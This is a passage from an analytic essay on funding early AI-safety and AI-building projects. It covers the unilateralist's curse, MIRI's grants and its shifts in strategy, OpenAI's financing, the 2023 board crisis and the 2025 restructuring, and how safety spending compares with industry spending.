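
*q* × (*g* − *s*).

The table uses invented figures, with *q* at 10%.

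| Chance of surviving without the AI | AI certain to be fatal | AI has a 50% chance of going well | AI has a 90% chance of going well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Down 3 points | Up 2 points | Up 6 points |
| 90% | Down 9 points | Down 4 points | No change |

If a bigger budget only helps a project's leaders finish, doubling *q* doubles the gain from a good plan and the loss from a bad one, but it can't turn a loss into a gain. This is the best argument against funding an ambitious project whose leaders may not know enough.

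The formula also explains why Yudkowsky accepted such risks. In 1999 he gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving, so on his figures an AI with a 40% chance of going well was worth running. If humanity's true chance without the AI was 90%, running it would have been a terrible decision. The nanowar forecast affected both how soon he wanted the AI and how safe he thought it had to be. By 2008 he had put the old design in the first column, where the money does harm on either forecast.

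He might still have stopped in time, since the Plan's preferred date for the seed AI was 2005 and he changed his mind in late 2002. But if he had been directing several teams of programmers, he might never have started the science fiction story. He would also have found it harder to act on what he learned. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalled how much status an AI researcher lost by saying "I'm not ready to write code". In 2002 he could stop by changing his own plans, but in a funded project he would have had to cancel the work of fifty employees while a donor waited for results. If the employees disagreed with him, the Plan gave them the right to leave with the code and finish it without him.

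### The unilateralist's curse

One of the Plan's rules for altering the future was to assume that, in a large group, at least one person will take the action you are worried about. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg studied what happens when everyone in the group means well in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

The unilateralist's curse can arise when several people can each start something that affects everybody. Each wants to act only if it would do more good than harm, but has to rely on an imperfect estimate. If the action would in fact do more harm than good, anyone who takes it will have badly overestimated its value. The more people there are who could act, the more likely it is that one of them makes a large enough mistake to go ahead. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased.

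If each of *N* people has an independent chance *p* of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is 10%, this is 41% for five people and 88% for twenty.

The Plan's search for a donor relied on the same arithmetic. Each millionaire was unlikely to say yes, but if enough were asked, one probably would. Asking them all is sensible if the project is good, but if it is harmful, the fundraiser is searching for someone who will mistakenly judge it worth funding.

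A donor can correct for this by asking what it would mean if everyone else had refused. Sensible bidders at an auction similarly bid less than they think an item is worth, because the winner has usually overestimated it. In an example by Bostrom and colleagues, the true values of initiatives and the errors in people's estimates both have a standard deviation of 1. If four people can each act alone, each should act only when their estimate is above 1, although any value above 0 would be enough if they knew it for certain.

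Other donors' refusals can be very strong evidence that a project is harmful. Suppose a donor thinks a project equally likely to be good or harmful, then studies it and approves. If the donor's judgement is right 90% of the time, the project has a 90% chance of being good. But if four other equally reliable donors have independently studied it and judged it harmful, the chance falls to about 1 in 730.

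Most refusals aren't like that. A millionaire who never reads the letter hasn't judged the Plan, so Silicon Valley's silence in 2000 was only weak evidence against it. Karnofsky's refusal in 2012 was much better evidence, because he had read most of what the institute had written. The calculation also assumes that people make mistakes independently, but members of the same mailing list may all make the same one. Five of them would then be hardly more likely to act wrongly than one, but asking the other four for advice would hardly help.

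Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), sums up one way to follow it as "comply in action, defy in thought", meaning that people keep their own opinions but let the group decide. Even letting only the tallest person decide would work fairly well, because the group would be exposed to an arbitrary member's errors rather than the most optimistic member's. A better rule is to defer to existing laws and customs that prevent people from acting alone. The Plan, by contrast, recommended preparing to evade such laws before they existed.

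The curse also applies to vetoes. If any one of five directors can veto a good project, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the chance that somebody blocks it is again 41%. Yudkowsky therefore had good reason to worry about a nervous board. But his remedy let any group of engineers with a funder go ahead, which brings back the risk that one mistaken group will pursue a harmful project.

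A majority vote does much better than either, though Yudkowsky had rejected voting of any kind. If five directors each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that three or more are wrong is under 1%, whether the project is good or harmful. The vote helps only if the directors think for themselves. If four of them follow the founder, the chance of a mistake goes back to 10%.

Some writers think the danger is exaggerated. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede the historical record doesn't clearly support their principle. Starting a charity for a cause most people laugh at is itself a unilateral act, and a strict rule of conformity would have stopped the institute from opening.

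Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. For example, a scientist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because a long series of later tests is meant to catch them. He thinks the curse matters most where society has no such protection, as with very rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he thinks future AI fits all three descriptions. The distinction is useful to a funder because other people can check a paper about AI after it appears, but if somebody runs a seed AI and it goes wrong, there may be nobody left to correct the mistake.

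### Paying for criticism

Keeping a project poor doesn't make it safe. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 and expected them to do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. A small project with a dangerous idea is also less able to pay somebody to check it.

In the formula above, money can raise *g* as well as *q*. Suppose a design has a fatal flaw and each reviewer has an independent 20% chance of noticing it. One reviewer will probably miss it, but the chance that at least one of ten notices it is 89%. But reviewers also raise false alarms. If each has an independent 10% chance of seeing a fatal flaw in a good design, and any of them can veto the design, ten reviewers will block 65% of good designs. An objection should therefore make the engineers stop and investigate, but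 it shouldn't automatically end the project.

Criticism also helps only if somebody listens. Gilliam's criticism in 2002 cost nothing, and Yudkowsky explained it away. People paid by the project may be less willing to object than a stranger. Armstrong describes how scientists who did risky experiments on flu viruses answered challenges by relying on internal reviews and on reviewers whose priorities were similar to their own. He thought these methods suited ordinary research but not research with a small chance of causing an enormous disaster. A donor worried about this could pay the critics separately, so that the project's leaders couldn't fire them.

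The Plan's open-source code would have let unpaid strangers look for mistakes, but it would also have let them run the program. When the institute switched to a private team, fewer people could misuse or criticise the code.

### Less careful rivals

A cautious project may lose the race to build powerful AI. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, made this objection in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought making an AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful one. He considered Yudkowsky's group unlikely to finish first or affect the future, because it was one small team among many, working on a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. Another commenter replied that in that case everybody was doomed.

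Yudkowsky answered that other researchers used the same argument to ignore problems that looked to him like "automatic killers". In the post itself, he suggested that losing to a rival frightened them in a way that killing everyone did not. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, said that speed is worth nothing to people who don't know whether their plan will end well.

An invented example shows when Legg's objection works. Suppose the rival's AI has a 5% chance of turning out well. A project that hurries has a 50% chance of finishing first and, if it does finish first, a 20% chance that its AI turns out well. If the project takes more care, those chances become 20% and 60%. Hurrying then gives humanity a 12.5% chance of a good result, and taking care gives it 16%. Hurrying is better if taking care cuts the chance of finishing first to below about 14%. But if the hurried design is certain to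 be fatal, as Yudkowsky came to believe his own had been, hurrying gives only a 2.5% chance, which is worse than the 5% from letting the rival finish first.

Carl Shulman, who also commented, thought a competitor's recklessness could sometimes justify cutting precautions, but that the reasoning went wrong when people applied it in a biased way. The physicist Joseph Rotblat's decisions show how hard such cases are to judge. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he realised in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion, and vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, and this set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

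### Research without construction

A donor who accepts all these worries can still fund research while refusing to fund building an AI. Yudkowsky complained in 2008 that the field had no place for somebody who intended to build an AI, didn't yet know how, and was trying to find out. Ben Goertzel replied in the comments that this was ordinary theoretical research, and that much of the academic field already did it.

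Such research could matter even if somebody else builds a powerful AI first. One reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested that if this happened while Yudkowsky was completing a theory of friendliness, it might be possible to combine the theory with the AI. The group working on the theory would then need influence over the AI's builders more than it would need its own programmers.

Yudkowsky was still open to large budgets for some projects. A commenter quoted a December 2002 message in which he said he would gladly share his ideas for improving human intelligence with anyone willing to spend at least $100 million a year on them.

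However, research and construction are hard to separate completely. In his reply to Legg, Yudkowsky argued that the problems of making an AI friendly are problems of how to build one, because doing the right thing "is not a module, it is the AI". If so, a good theory of friendliness will also help people build other kinds of AI. Murray and his colleagues had this worry in 2011, when they told Karnofsky why the institute didn't publish everything it learned. Even if a donor requires the researchers not to build anything, it can't require the same of everybody who reads their papers.

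## What happened when large sums arrived

Large sums arrived later than hoped for in the Plan, and they did not always go to the people who had argued for them. MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, spent $1.3 million in 2012 and $7.7 million in 2020. OpenAI opened in December 2015 with a pledge of $1 billion, and ten years later investors valued it at about $500 billion. Peter Thiel backed both organizations. Both wanted very capable AI to turn out well, but MIRI spent its money mostly on theory, while OpenAI set out to build it.

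### Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI

In 2013 MIRI changed its name and turned to full-time mathematical research. Its main programme, Agent Foundations, dealt with basic questions about how an extremely capable machine ought to reason, such as what odds it should give a mathematical statement that would take too much computing to prove. Donors who feared a seed AI could fund this work without funding anyone to build one. In the summer of 2015, 263 donors gave $631,957. Soares (2015), the new executive director, announced it as MIRI's biggest fundraiser to date.

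The next year MIRI received $500,000 from the Open Philanthropy Project, which had grown out of GiveWell and got most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. MIRI said the grant was its largest to date and that it planned to double its research team again (MIRI 2016). Karnofsky, who in 2012 had told donors to hold back, was one of the three people mainly responsible for the decision.

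Open Philanthropy made the grant "despite our strong reservations" about the research, after an unusually thorough attempt to judge it. MIRI picked five results from the previous eighteen months for review, favouring work by newer staff because Open Philanthropy wanted to know what one more researcher would add. Four technical advisers, including Dario Amodei, and eight outside academics shared the reviewing. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

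The advisers compared the five results to what an intelligent graduate student with no supervisor might produce in one to three years. MIRI had spent roughly $2.5 million in those eighteen months. Judging that spending by the five results is unfair to MIRI, since they were only a selection and the money also paid for other things, but the outcome is hard to see as a success. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. It may have been right, although a group with weak results would probably have predicted the same.

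Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers at $250,000 to $375,000 each. It decided against this because MIRI's progress seemed slow and its agenda less useful than others Open Philanthropy could fund. It gave the smaller sum partly because it wasn't sure of its own judgement, and few people were qualified to correct it. It also thought MIRI had done good in the past that nobody could have predicted. Conversations with MIRI's staff had contributed to Open Philanthropy's decision to work on the risks of AI.

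In 2017 the outcome changed after a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation wrote a very favourable review of "logical induction", MIRI's answer to the question about unproved statements. According to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Open Philanthropy's account of that year's grant, most of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, but it now saw a much stronger case that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. It gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of its budget. Open Philanthropy was now reasoning more like Karnofsky's critics, since one good review could hardly have made so surprising a claim credible on the narrow bell curve he had used as an example in 2011.

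Open Philanthropy added $2,652,500 in 2019, and MIRI (2020) announced a further $7,703,750 over two years. The four grants came to $14.6 million. A committee set the last two amounts by combining its members' judgements. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, lists most of the 2020 money in an entry titled *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which adds little about the merits. There is therefore much less published reasoning for the largest grant than for the smallest.

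### A bigger team and a failed programme

The table shows MIRI's spending alongside its main work. The figures come from tax returns, Open Philanthropy's review and the fundraising appeal by MIRI (2025).

| Year | Spending | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $1.3 million | Conferences, rationality training, some research |
| 2015 | $1.65 million | Agent Foundations |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | New, more engineering-heavy research |
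| 2022 | $5.4 million | Looking for another direction |
| 2025 | About $7.1 million | Public communication and policy |
| 2026 | $8 million (middle forecast) | The same, with more staff |

The 2020 figure is about $5 million in 2000 dollars, so even at its largest, MIRI reached about half of the Plan's $10 million level.

The growth paid for a research programme that MIRI began in 2017. Its researchers hoped to find new foundations for AI, so that people could follow what a very capable system was thinking. In *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update*, MIRI said that with ten times its funding it would have several ways to recruit much faster. It never got that much, but the next year it announced $1.7 million in large gifts and grants and two new researchers. By late 2018, it was working with a budget of $4.4 million to $5.5 million (MIRI 2018). It had set out to hire about ten research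 staff in two years and had hired eight. A ninth was about to start, which would bring the research team to 20.

The part of the Plan in which money turns into full-time staff worked more or less as Yudkowsky had expected, but the research did not. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong, and he didn't list a shortage of money as a possible cause.

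He thought the researchers were moving too slowly, given how soon advanced AI might arrive, and that it was better to give up slow work and look for something else. This kind of reasoning from a deadline led MIRI to drop a project in 2020, though Yudkowsky had used it in 2000 to argue for spending more on one.

Outsiders can't tell which of Soares's explanations is right. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) explained that the institute had decided to share less of its research by default. Years later, a commenter under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* asked for a list of outputs and budgets, or at least the number of hours spent on projects too dangerous to describe. The commenter thought secrecy might be reasonable when asking large private donors for money but was a poor approach to public fundraising. Secrecy also left MIRI with fewer critics who could have spotted a mistake in the theory.

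### Twenty million dollars and no plan

Less than five months after Soares's admission, MIRI received its largest gift to date. An anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave it digital tokens, which it sold for $15,592,829, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave another $4,378,159. *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (MIRI, 2021) reports both gifts, which together would have covered more than two and a half years of MIRI's spending at its 2020 rate.

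A cryptocurrency boom is a good example of the kind of windfall the Plan predicted. The Plan recommended moving up a level, but MIRI didn't. Its spending fell, and was lower in 2022 than in any other year from 2019 to 2024.

In 2022, MIRI's staff said they would think it crazy not to fund anybody whose ideas had even a shred of hope, at MIRI or elsewhere, but they couldn't find people with such ideas. After that, they most wanted executives who could run a large project without constant help from Yudkowsky. Money could pay both kinds of people once they turned up, but MIRI had no reliable way to use it to find or develop them.

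Yudkowsky described a similar problem in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a transcript of a September 2021 online conversation. He couldn't see a way out "through hard work alone". He had a few machine learning ideas to try, but they needed fairly large projects that published nothing and employed only trustworthy people, and he didn't think anyone could yet run such a project. One participant replied that finding five suitable people didn't seem impossible and that more money would solve the problem of computing power. The participant may have been right, but didn't explain how money could secure trustworthy people.

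Under the terms of the large gift, MIRI could spend no more than $2.5 million of it in each of the next four years, and the remaining $5.6 million became available only in 2025. By then MIRI had a plan that nobody had thought of when the donor made the gift, and the terms had preserved a good deal of money for it. The delayed part alone equaled almost four-fifths of what MIRI spent in 2025.

### From research to persuasion

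MIRI's plan was to stop other people from building superhuman AI. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named public communication and policy change as the new top priority. The institute had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) stated the objective as a worldwide shutdown of that development.

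The Plan had recommended evading regulation, if necessary by moving the work from country to country. By 2025 MIRI was drafting an international agreement that would prevent such a project from evading regulation by moving.

Yudkowsky still doubted this approach in the 2021 conversation. When somebody suggested stirring up public fear of AI research, he asked what it would achieve beyond a delay of three months, or perhaps two years. He worried that officials would conclude they had to build a powerful AI before anybody else did. The reaction to ChatGPT changed MIRI's view, because the public and policymakers took the danger more seriously than its staff had expected. One colleague disagreed with the new priority because he thought research remained MIRI's main advantage over other groups and doubted that regulation would come quickly.

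Vermeer (2024), in *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update*, reported $16 million in reserves and no urgent need for more. A year later the reserves were down to $10 million, and MIRI held its first fundraiser since 2019. It wanted enough to cover two years of spending at $8 million a year, and was $6 million short. Its communications team had about seven full-time members, and MIRI was unsure whether it would hire one or two more or many more, partly because of money.

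Money had become a constraint again because the work had changed. MIRI wanted people to follow AI news, keep in touch with journalists and find out which arguments persuaded people. These jobs require competence but not new discoveries, and a larger budget can pay for several of them at once. Their results are harder to judge. Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reached seventh place on a *New York Times* bestseller list and cost far more to produce and promote than it earned. Members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking, but MIRI considered it too early to judge its effect with confidence.

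MIRI's 2025 fundraiser brought in about $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Jaan Tallinn. That was 57% of the target, but the most MIRI had ever raised from a fundraiser. Then an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Moskovitz gave $10 million. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), its reserves roughly tripled.

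These contributions total $16.3 million. Moskovitz, the anonymous donor and the Survival and Flourishing Fund supplied 89% of it, a little more than the 80% Yudkowsky had expected from large donors. MIRI thought a weak cryptocurrency market might have reduced the smaller gifts. It now has something close to the very rich backer Yudkowsky had hoped for, but one person's change of mind could still upset its plans.

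MIRI's history gives some support to Yudkowsky's case for slack, because reserves let the institute abandon a failing programme, spend two years thinking and start again without closing. It supports his larger claim much less. MIRI's spending more than quadrupled between 2015 and 2020 without producing the research result its leaders wanted, which fits Karnofsky's doubts about extra money and Yudkowsky's own later view that discoveries have to come one after another. The history also supports Thiel's argument about leverage fairly well. MIRI helped persuade Open Philanthropy to work on AI risk mostly through what it did in its poorer years, and that may have mattered more than anything it bought with the later grants.

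### OpenAI's billion dollars

MIRI's early work also helped inspire OpenAI, a much richer organisation. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai" and had probably done more than anyone to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. By then, Yudkowsky had for years wanted to slow it down.

Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator, founded OpenAI with Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others. The nonprofit intended to build advanced AI for everyone's benefit. In December 2015 it announced that Musk, Thiel, Amazon Web Services and other backers had committed $1 billion, and that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years.

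Emails that OpenAI published in 2024 show that Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them to announce a much larger sum "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. The announced pledge was $1 billion. OpenAI says the nonprofit eventually received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. If the total was about $135 million, donors gave roughly 14% of the pledge.

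Even so, the pledge alone may have helped OpenAI recruit. To join, a researcher with a good offer from Google had to believe that OpenAI would still exist in three years, and $1 billion made that easier to believe. Yudkowsky had hoped his first $100,000 would have a similar effect.

OpenAI never tried to keep its spending low. In 2016 it paid Sutskever, its leading researcher, more than $1.9 million, about 40 times what Muehlhauser had earned four years earlier. Its tax filing for 2017 shows that it spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, more than MIRI spent in total in any year up to 2025.

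OpenAI's leaders concluded in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a nonprofit could raise. In March 2019 they set up a company that could take money from investors, under the control of the nonprofit's board. They said they needed the money to pay for computing and talented staff and to build AI supercomputers. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would receive anything above that. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

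Yudkowsky had doubted that investors would back such a project, but OpenAI attracted investors even though its legal documents advised them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". His worry that investors would want to own the work has proved more accurate.

### The staff against the board

The nonprofit's directors could still dismiss the chief executive whatever the investors thought. On 17 November 2023, four of the six removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them. They gave almost no details. Brockman, who lost his post as chairman, resigned the same day.

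Within three days, Microsoft had offered to hire both men to lead a new research group, and more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join them unless Altman returned and the directors resigned. The employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Sutskever, one of the four directors who had removed Altman, also signed. By 22 November Altman had an agreement to return, and only one of those four directors kept a seat on the board.

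The staff's threat was almost the same as the one Yudkowsky had proposed in the Plan. It worked because they could go to another organisation with a very rich funder and enough computers. They had little need to take the code with them, since Microsoft already had rights to use much of OpenAI's technology.

In other ways the 2023 dispute was quite unlike the Plan. The Plan's open code and accounts would have let outsiders judge such a quarrel for themselves, but in 2023 most of the people signing the letter can't have known what evidence the directors had. Unlike the Plan's engineers, who had no shares, many of them also had a financial interest in the result, because employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at roughly $86 billion.

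According to the letter, the directors had told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. That position is at least coherent for a nonprofit founded to protect humanity. But the employees' threat to leave for Microsoft removed the option, because they would have continued the same work there, outside the directors' authority.

The directors may have been wrong to dismiss Altman. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety or the pace of development. It also found that Altman's conduct had not made his removal necessary. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said he had withheld information from the board for years. The events of 2023 are therefore good evidence about whether a board can resist its staff and its main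 funder together, but poor evidence about what happens when a board tries to stop a dangerous AI.

People who wanted more caution had already benefited from the right to leave. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic, which raised $124 million in 2021. The new organisation put more emphasis on safety, but it was also another well-funded company building powerful AI.

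### The 2025 recapitalisation

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the nonprofit would no longer control the business. Musk had already sued, arguing that OpenAI had abandoned its original purpose. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to halt the change while Musk's case continued. In May, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

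OpenAI completed a revised version of its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation still appoints the company's directors. The attorneys general allowed the change on conditions, including that directors deciding safety and security questions must consider only the mission and not shareholders' returns.

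The OpenAI Foundation's share of the company was worth about $130 billion, almost a thousand times what donors had given. By that measure, the donations were extraordinarily well used. But the new structure removed the cap on investors' profits. The cap would have mattered most if AI created nearly unlimited wealth, a case OpenAI's founders talked about, because almost all of that wealth would have gone to the nonprofit. Under the new structure, the Foundation would get about a quarter.

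The OpenAI nonprofit's control over the company is also difficult to value. The old board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, but he was reinstated within a week.

OpenAI's history is the best support for the claim in the Plan that building an extremely capable AI would take an enormous amount of money, especially for computers. It also supports starting before all the money has arrived, since OpenAI began with a small part of its pledge. But it also supports the warning that funding on this scale changes who is in charge. Investors and employees gained a stake in continuing, which made the project harder for its own board to stop. The company's growth does not show whether the money made the AI any safer.

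### Safety budgets and development budgets

The largest technology companies now spend far more than the salaries the early AI-safety community argued about. After the first-quarter results in 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, up from $410 billion in 2025. Much of it is for AI data centres.

In 2025, the four companies spent as much every nine minutes, on average, as MIRI spent in the whole year. Early that year, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) invited applications for about $40 million in grants for technical AI safety research, an amount the companies spent every 51 minutes.

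The OpenAI Foundation could change this a little. It has said it will commit $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI, without a fixed timetable. If it spent a fifth of that on AI safety over ten years, it would spend $500 million a year. The four companies' capital spending for 2026 would still be 1,450 times as large.

The comparison is rough because data centres also serve ordinary customers, and AI companies pay for safety research that doesn't appear in any charity's accounts. Safety research also doesn't have to cost as much as development, and MIRI's experience in 2021 is a reason to doubt that philanthropists could usefully close the gap even if they had the money. But the figures do show how little donors can now achieve by trying to outspend the people building AI, which was the Plan's strategy.

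In 2026 some of those people called for AI development to slow down. That September Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry-wide effort to coordinate the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to ANI. Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to admit the evaluators. Promising to slow down alone is harder, because less careful rivals may then win. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta competes with both, implied that the industry had no need to slow down.

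### Why two cases can't settle it

MIRI and OpenAI differed in their aims, methods and staff as well as their budgets, and OpenAI started after researchers had found that neural networks improve a great deal with more data and computing power. An institute with $100 million in 2000 could not have bought the chips of 2019, and it might well have spent the money on the Flare programming language.

Success also attracts money. Microsoft made its largest investment in OpenAI after ChatGPT became famous, and Moskovitz's $10 million came after MIRI's book became a bestseller. So when rich organisations have achieved more, the achievements may have come before the money. People also remember OpenAI because it succeeded, and easily forget well-funded AI projects that failed.

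An invented calculation illustrates how little the two histories prove. Suppose that if large budgets usually decide whether such a project succeeds, a project like OpenAI has a 30% chance of doing as well as it did, and a programme like MIRI's has an 80% chance of failing anyway because the problem is so hard. If large budgets usually don't decide success, suppose the chances are 20% and 90%. Someone who initially thought the two views equally likely, and treated the cases as independent, would end up 57% confident that large budgets usually decide success. Even that small increase is probably too large, because the cases aren't fully independent: Yudkowsky influenced both organisations and Thiel helped to fund both.
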